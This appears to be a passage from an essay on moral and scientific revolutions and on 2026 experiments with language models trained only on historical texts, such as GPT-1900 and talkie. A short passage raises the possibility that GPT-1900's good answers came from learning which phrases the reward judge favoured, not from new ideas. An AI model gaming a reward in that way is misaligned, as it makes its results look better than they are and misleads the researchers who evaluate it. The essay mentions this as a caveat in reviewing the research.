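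Corfield reports that MacIntyre illustrated how far apart two upbringings can be by imagining someone in Ireland in 1700 who belonged to both the Irish and the English communities. To the Irish, Doire Colmcille was the oak grove of St Columba, with a continuous history since 546. To the English it was Londonderry, a seventeenth-century settlement, and using that name took for granted that the settlement was legitimate. The English thought anyone could acquire land that belonged to nobody. The Irish thought common land belonged to nobody precisely because nobody could make it private property, so the same act was a lawful purchase to one side and a theft to the other.

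MacIntyre thought that modern languages can describe both views but do not help people choose between them, because their speakers share too few assumptions. Copies of one person have the opposite problem of sharing too many. A thousand copies of an English planter would quickly agree that he owned his land, so they would not need to learn why anyone denied it.

People sometimes replace one moral framework with another. In *The Structure of Moral Revolutions* (2019), the American philosopher Robert Baker argued that such changes follow a pattern like the one Kuhn found in science. One of his cases is the dissection of the dead. Most people in eighteenth-century Britain thought it a desecration, and an act of 1752 made it part of the punishment for murder. But executions did not supply enough bodies to train surgeons. Thieves dug up corpses to sell, and in Edinburgh in 1828 William Burke and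 William Hare murdered sixteen people to sell their bodies.

The philosopher Jeremy Bentham held that an act is right if it produces the most happiness overall, and a corpse has no happiness to lose. He left his body for dissection, and a friend dissected it before an audience in June 1832. Less than two months later, Parliament passed the Anatomy Act, which let surgeons take unclaimed bodies. Many were those of people who had died in workhouses, which housed the very poor. Today people volunteer to leave their bodies to medical schools, and most others admire them for it.

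A follower of Bentham can give an account of this change that MacIntyre might have accepted. The old view could not solve the shortage of bodies. People held it partly because they believed the dead needed whole bodies for the resurrection, and partly because of the link with murderers.

An opponent in 1832 could have predicted the same outcome for a different reason. Surgeons wanted bodies, the poor had no vote, and once the law allowed the practice, people would get used to it. Within a few generations they would see nothing wrong with it and call their ancestors superstitious. On this account the change was drift, meaning that people's standards changed without good reason.

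Later generations would almost certainly approve of dissection whether people had discovered that it was acceptable or had merely got used to it, so their approval can't show which happened. A wrong theory of gravity, by contrast, would have given 43 arcseconds for Mercury only by luck.

Other evidence is a little stronger. Bentham's principle gives everybody's happiness equal weight, which is a reason to object to a law whose burden fell mainly on the poor. Reformers later objected, and in the twentieth century volunteers replaced unclaimed bodies as Britain's main source of bodies. This correction would be surprising if people had only been getting used to whatever surgeons wanted. But the test relies on a principle of the new framework, and somebody who thought that the dead themselves have a claim on the living would not accept it.

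### Endorsement as the only standard

Suppose a Hugh of 1800 believes dissection is a desecration and asks his copies whether surgeons should be allowed to do it. If he first asks what surgeons learn from it, he will read about operations and lives saved, and may come to see his revulsion as a prejudice. If he first asks what people owe the dead, he may build a careful theory of that duty and then treat the surgeons' argument as a temptation. Both versions could reason without error, and each may end up sure that he took the right path.

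Some philosophers hold that what is good for a person is whatever he would want after ideal reflection, with full information and no mistakes in reasoning. HCH is one precise version of that idea and shares its known difficulties. Connie Rosati argued in 1995 that a person may have no reason to follow a fully informed version of himself who has become, in effect, somebody else. David Enoch asked in 2005 why ideal conditions should matter at all on this view. People trust a clear view of a ship more than a foggy one because it is more likely to be accurate. But if what is good for a person is simply whatever ideal reflection produces, the ideal conditions can't be justified on the grounds that they make reflection more accurate.

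If defenders let people choose their own ideal conditions, someone must still decide whether a person's present self or his improved self chooses. His present self may choose badly, and his improved self will usually approve of whatever produced him, as both versions of Hugh do. More reflection does not obviously settle the matter either, because a tree with eleven levels may lead to a different answer from a tree with ten, and it is not clear that we should always prefer the larger one.

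One serious reply from defenders of HCH is that endorsement on reflection is the only standard there is. Anyone who calls a change drift is relying on his own judgment, which he trusts because it survives reflection. If he has a good argument, a copy can think of it or Hugh can read it, and it becomes part of the reflection. If he has no argument, it is hard to see what his objection is. A philosopher who believes in moral facts that don't depend on anyone's opinion is no better placed, since she too has to discover them by thinking.

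It would be a mistake to answer this by demanding a standard from outside all reflection, because nobody has one.

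## What have language models trained only on old texts shown?

Researchers can train a language model (a program that learns to predict the next piece of a text) only on texts written up to a chosen year. They can then question many copies of it, which they could not do with a physicist from 1900. The copies all start with the same knowledge, and the model's makers know roughly what that knowledge includes. Several people released models of this kind in 2026, partly to see whether one could arrive at a theory developed after its texts were written.

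### General relativity from the texts of 1911

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, described the best-known test in a talk at the Indian Institute of Science on 17 February 2026. He suggested training a system on knowledge up to about 1911 and seeing whether it could come up with general relativity, as Einstein did (IISc, *Fireside Chat*, 2026). He meant this as a test of general intelligence, which he defines as having all the cognitive abilities of humans. He thought today's systems would clearly fail and that one able to pass was still a few years away.

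How much a model would have to work out for itself depends heavily on its cutoff year. A model trained on everything written through 1911 would have the equivalence principle in its training data and would only have to cover the last part of Einstein's route, to curved space-time, while a model trained on nothing written after 1900 would have to find special relativity first.

In May 2026 five researchers published a fuller protocol called the Einstein Test. A committee of experts chooses a past breakthrough, collects everything people knew before it, and makes sure the system has learned nothing later. The testers then point the system to the problems that troubled scientists at the time, without emphasising facts that only hindsight shows to be important. The system may ask for experimental results, and a team of experts supplies them if scientists of the period could have obtained them.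 The system passes if its answer is formally equivalent to the historical theory, or better.

This proposal allows more than HCH does, since HCH's copies cannot ask for an experiment. It does not specify how long a system may take or how many breakthroughs it must reproduce. The experiments so far follow only parts of the proposal.

### A model that stops at 1900

Michael Hla, an independent researcher, came closest to running such a test. He trained a model called GPT-1900, which has about 3.3 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), on about 22 billion tokens (words and pieces of words) from before 1900. *GPT-1900 Contradiction RL v6*, the published description of one version, lists three further stages:

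1. The model trained on more physics texts from the period.
2. It trained on examples of questions and answers about physics.
3. It tried to explain observations that contradict nineteenth-century physics, and received rewards for better reasoning.

One of these observations was the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of a metal. If light is a wave, brighter light should give each electron more energy. In fact, brighter light releases more electrons, and the energy of each depends on the light's colour. Einstein explained this in 1905 by supposing that light delivers its energy in packets of size hν, where ν is the frequency and h is a constant. An electron then leaves with at most

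hν − W,

where W is the energy it needs to escape from the metal.

Hla's prompts listed the observations beside the assumptions of classical physics and asked which assumption was wrong. A modern language model judged the answers, most of which were failures. Hla's model tended to use classical concepts, apparently even more so after the extra physics training. Its best answers concerned the photoelectric effect. The Chinese newspaper report *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* ("Can AI achieve 'Einstein-style' scientific breakthroughs?"; 张, 2026) describes one in which light breaks up into a great many separate pulses. This is close to Einstein's packets, but the model did not develop the idea. Hla also gave it the thought experiment about an observer in a lift, which had helped lead Einstein to general relativity.

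The effect of the physics training, if it is real, looks like what Kuhn would have expected, since he thought people acquire a paradigm by working through its problems. But it may have a simpler explanation, because training on more nineteenth-century physics would make nineteenth-century phrases more probable even if the model had not acquired a paradigm.

Hla warned that the good answers might be parroting, or might have been shaped by what the judge rewarded. The second worry is serious because the judge's knowledge includes Einstein's work, so each reward gives the model information about whether it is getting closer to the right answer. The published version went through 385 steps of this training. A model could learn which phrases earn rewards without having any new idea. The published version scored 0.58 on Hla's physics evaluation, but the description gives no score from before the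 reward training, so it is hard to say how much the training added.

The prompts also helped the models. If a prompt lists five assumptions and one of them is false, a random guess will identify the false one a fifth of the time, whereas a physicist in 1900 had no such list to choose from.

The failures are as hard to interpret as the successes. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, tested the base version of GPT-1900 on school science questions, most of which have four options. It got 36.7% of the easier set right and 23.9% of the harder set, where guessing would give about 25%. Modern wording probably lowered these scores somewhat, since the model's score on a test of everyday common sense rose from 32.3% to 36.0% when they rewrote the test in the prose of the period. Hugh had a physics degree, so the failure of a model this weak at school science to overturn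 classical physics is very weak evidence about him.

### Larger models from 1913 and 1930

Luo and colleagues trained their own 7.24-billion-parameter model on English texts published between 1700 and 1913. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes a larger model, with 13 billion parameters, trained on 260 billion tokens of text from before 1931. Luo and colleagues compared all three models on the science questions and on historical events. A model counted as recalling an event only if it gave the right year and a correct fact about the event that was not in the question.

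| Model | Texts up to | Easier science questions right | Earlier events recalled |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1900 | 1900 | 36.7% | 5.6% |
| Luo and colleagues' model | 1913 | 43.3% | 6.2% |
| talkie | 1930 | 55.8% | 34.5% |

The science scores are for the base models, and the other column is for versions further trained to answer questions. A modern model with only 4 billion parameters got 77.4% of the science questions right.

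No one has published a discovery test of either of the two larger models. Levine and colleagues suggest checking whether talkie could arrive at later inventions, such as Igor Sikorsky's helicopter patent of 1935 or Alan Turing's abstract computer of 1936, but they give no results. They did measure how probable nearly 5,000 short descriptions of historical events were according to the model. Descriptions of events after 1930 were less probable, especially those of the 1950s and 1960s.

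The most interesting test used computer programs, which no text from 1930 contains. The researchers put a few short programs in the prompt and gave the model 100 attempts at each new problem. It solved a few. In one case, an example program moved every letter five places forward in the alphabet, and the model wrote the program that moves them back by changing a plus sign to a minus sign. All its correct answers were either a single line or a small change to an example. This is a modest case of learning an unfamiliar notation from exemplars, as science students do in Kuhn's account, but the researchers had to supply the exemplars.

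Keeping later knowledge out of the training data has proved difficult. The 13-billion-parameter talkie can give some details about the Second World War and the division of Germany, and 张 reports that it could sometimes answer questions about the 1950s. Luo and colleagues traced two of their model's leaks, the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 and the American Civil Rights Act of 1964, to periodicals that libraries had catalogued under the year of their first issue. Such leaks are rare. By the looser of Luo and colleagues' two standards, no model showed knowledge of more than 0.9% of events after its cutoff. But a single popular account of curved space could spoil a test of general relativity, and if a model did produce the theory, somebody would have to search billions of words to rule out such a leak.

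These collections are also almost entirely in English. Einstein published in German, and Ricci and Levi-Civita set out the mathematics he needed in French. An English model with a cutoff of 1913 may therefore have been trained on little of the work that Hassabis's test presupposes.

### Moving the earth

De Bernardis (2026), in *Domain Adaptation and Reasoning Frameworks in Language Models*, studied an older revolution, the move from earth-centred to sun-centred astronomy. That change suits a model without experimental data because Copernicus mostly rearranged things that astronomers already had words for.

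He trained a small model, with 110 million parameters, on 2,851 books from which he had tried to remove all modern astronomy. He then trained a copy further on astronomy from before Copernicus, including Ptolemy and Aristotle. Each model completed 1,680 sentences in an old-fashioned style, and a modern model labelled the completions.

| Content of the completions | Before the old astronomy | After it |
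|---|---|---|
| The earth moves (any mention) | 8.3% | 5.7% |
| The earth moves (clear statement) | 4.2% | 3.3% |
| The earth stands still or is at the centre | 3.3% | 1.9% |
| No clear position | 41% | 54% |

One completion, in a muddled passage about Saturn, includes the words "the whole earth moves on its axis, and revolves naturally about one center". De Bernardis reasoned that if the filtering worked, such sentences must come from recombining the remaining text. He did not claim more, because about 94% of the output was only partly coherent.

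There are simpler explanations than recombination. The general collection includes fairly recent novels and histories, and a filter can miss a remark about the turning earth. A model could also pick up the claim from writers who rejected it, unless the filter removed those passages too. Ptolemy argued against people who thought the earth rotates, and Aristotle against followers of Pythagoras who thought it circled a central fire.

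De Bernardis also trained a modern 7-billion-parameter model on the same historical astronomy texts. The model then explained the sky with spheres and epicycles much more often. But within each style of answer, old or modern, the proportion that put the earth at the centre changed little. The extra training mostly changed how often the model used each vocabulary. This resembles Kuhn's bilingual historian, who can speak as an Aristotelian without forgetting Newton. It also means that training a modern model on Ptolemy does not turn it into a Ptolemaic astronomer.

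### Hiding the answer from a modern model

The most capable models were trained on thousands of accounts of general relativity, so asking them to discover it cannot show whether they could have done so unaided. *AInstein*, by Mishra, Sahu and colleagues, gets around this by disguising known discoveries as puzzles without the technical terms and asking models to solve them.

*Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) measured how much difference a disguise makes. An open model with 20 billion parameters received two rival explanations and had to pick the one that reinterpreted the existing theory. For example, in 1984 Dan Shechtman and his colleagues reported a solid whose symmetry was impossible for a crystal under the definition used at the time. Linus Pauling replied that it was several ordinary crystals grown together. The model made each of five such choices twelve times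 in each of three conditions, and guessing would be right half the time.

| Choice | Names kept | Names replaced | Names replaced, measures of fit removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dark energy, or dust that dims distant supernovae | 67% | 42% | 50% |
| Einstein's relativity, or Lorentz's ether theory | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| A new kind of crystal, or ordinary crystals grown together | 100% | 50% | 42% |
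| Two invented cases | 83% | 25% | 38% |
| All five | 87% | 48% | 53% |

The model still did well on relativity when the names were removed, because the formula contains 1/√(1 − v²), which it could recognise whatever the letters stood for. Excluding relativity, the model was right in only 17 of 48 attempts without the names, which is worse than tossing a coin.

This is the most direct evidence so far on whether a model can recognise a new framework on its merits, and it is discouraging. It is also limited, because there were only five cases, and repeating each one twelve times does not make them more varied. The model did well on the invented cases when they kept their names, although no history book describes them, so the names must help in some way besides prompting recall. A physicist might also struggle to choose between two theories if every term in them were replaced with a meaningless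 label.

A test of a different skill gave a more hopeful result. In *Chronologic*, Underwood, Qiu and colleagues (2026) asked models 866 questions based on 187 texts published between 1831 and 1930, to be answered as a writer of the time would have. They then gave each model its own low-scoring answers alongside a correct one. Models that reason before answering could usually reject their own bad answers. Baumgaertner and Molyneux would have expected checking to be the easier task. But these models know a good deal about the nineteenth century, whereas the 20-billion-parameter model was closer to Hugh looking at curved space-time for the first time.

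The same benchmark offers some evidence that training on old texts gives a model an old point of view. On knowledge and inference questions, talkie gave the highest probability to the right answer 44.0% of the time, compared with 34.1% for a model of the same design trained on the modern web.

### Is there a jump that language models cannot make?

Some researchers think such experiments will keep failing whatever the size of the model. Zahavy (2026), in *LLMs can’t jump*, starts from a diagram that Einstein drew in a letter to his friend Maurice Solovine. An intuitive jump leads from experience to axioms, and logic then leads from the axioms to consequences that people can check. Zahavy, who works at Google DeepMind, argues as follows:

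1. Induction, or generalising from many observations, cannot explain general relativity, because Einstein had very few relevant observations.
2. Deduction cannot explain it either, because the axioms are premises and nothing earlier implies them.
3. Discovery therefore needs abduction, which means proposing a new explanation.
4. Language models are good at induction and rapidly improving at deduction, but they have no mechanism for abduction.

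He allows that a language model given Einstein's assumptions could plausibly work out the rest. But he thinks that to reach the assumptions itself, it would need a model of the physical world that it can simulate, in place of people's bodily experience.

The first two steps of the argument are persuasive, but they concern Einstein. The fourth concerns language models, and the history of physics cannot establish it. A model learns by predicting text, and because much of that text records people proposing explanations, predicting it well takes some skill at proposing them. How much skill a model gains has to be measured. The appeal to bodily experience is also weaker than it looks, because Einstein had presumably never fallen off a roof and could describe the falling man to other people in a sentence.

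*LLMs Don't Pay for the Jump* (2026) makes a similar case with Max Planck. Classical physics implied that a hot body should radiate energy of frequency ν with density

8πν²kT / c³,

where T is the temperature and k is a constant. This grows without limit as the frequency rises. Planck's formula of 1900 replaces it with

(8πhν³ / c³) / (e^(hν/kT) − 1),

which agrees at low frequencies and falls away at high ones. For green light from a body at 1,000 kelvin, the classical formula is too large by a factor of about a hundred billion. The paper argues that scientists can absorb a small discrepancy by adjusting a theory, but that an infinite one forces them to adopt new axioms.

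The history supports this less well than it seems to. Planck first found his formula by looking for a curve to fit new measurements, and physicists began to worry about the infinity only some years later. If Kuhn was right that Planck meant nothing physical by his "energy elements" before 1907, the new axiom came well after the formula that needed it. These critics agree that models are good at fitting curves. The model would then need somebody, or something, to take the formula seriously enough to ask what it means.

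An experiment by Sendhil Mullainathan, a computer scientist at MIT, bears on that step. 张 reports that Mullainathan and his colleagues gave a model of orbital mechanics many simulated planetary systems that all obeyed Newton's law, hoping it would arrive at the law of gravity. Instead, it produced a different wrong law for each system. A physicist would have rejected these laws because, taken together, they lacked simplicity and scope. Mullainathan wants people to judge such models by the simplicity and scope of their theories as well as by their predictions, and these are most of the criteria on Kuhn's list. However, the model was not rewarded for preferring one law to many, so the result may reflect its training more than what such models could do.

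The optimists have better evidence from mathematics. In May 2026 an AI system disproved a conjecture that the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős had made 80 years earlier. Mullainathan called this real conceptual progress because the system introduced some small new abstractions and did not just search by brute force, though it also relied on ideas already in the literature. The result makes it hard to maintain that models can only generalise from examples. But Erdős had asked the question and mathematicians already agreed on what would count as an answer, so in Kuhn's terms the disproof was outstanding normal science.

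*Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) approaches the limits mathematically, using a method that I. J. Good and Alan Turing devised for estimating how much a sample has missed. If a birdwatcher records 100 birds and 8 of them belong to species she has seen only once, the chance that the next bird belongs to a new species is about 8%. Likewise, the share of facts that appear exactly once in a model's training data indicates how much lies outside that data, which is where discoveries have to come from.

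In an earlier theory, by Adam Kalai and Santosh Vempala, almost all plausible statements outside the data are false, so no learning method could discover anything. The new paper adds a "frontier" of statements that the data make more likely without settling them. If each statement on the frontier has between a 10% and a 30% chance of being true, a model that draws from it will produce between one and about four discoveries for every nine falsehoods, and another method is needed to tell them apart. The new theory assumes a fixed set of statements from the start, as Solomonoff's list of programs does. It therefore applies best to discoveries that people could already state, such as which of two known drugs works, and less well to ones that need new concepts.

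### Many copies of one model

The experiments above mostly test one model at a time, while HCH would use a great many copies. Groups of models have so far worked only on ordinary questions with known answers.

In 2025 Elliot Kim and colleagues compared the mistakes of more than 350 language models. On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. If a question had three wrong options, each equally likely to be chosen, two independent models that both got it wrong would agree only a third of the time. The larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies and had different designs.

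Hangfan Zhang and colleagues tested five ways of having several copies of a model debate a question in the same year, using nine benchmarks and four different models. The debates often did no better than asking one model several times and taking its most common answer, although they used more computation. The results consistently improved when the debaters were different models.

Copies of a model may also be poor judges of each other. Shashwat Goel and colleagues found in 2025 that a model grading answers tends to give higher marks to models whose mistakes resemble its own, and a copy's mistakes resemble its own most closely.

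These results fit the expectation that copying removes slips but not shared errors. They probably understate the problem for new theories, because a question with four options already includes the right answer. They may also understate how much a mixed group could offer. Levine and colleagues point out that modern models are all closely related, since they learned from the web or from other models trained on it. Their differences are more like those among physicists from several universities in 1900 than those between a Newtonian and an Aristotelian.

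Govindan Rangarajan, who shared the stage with Hassabis, thought that training on many people's ratings averages out whatever is unusual. To make models differ more, he proposed apprenticing each one to a single leading scientist, which might eventually produce rival schools of models with different ideas about which problems matter. A simpler first step would be to have talkie argue with its modern twin, which has the same design but was trained on different texts.
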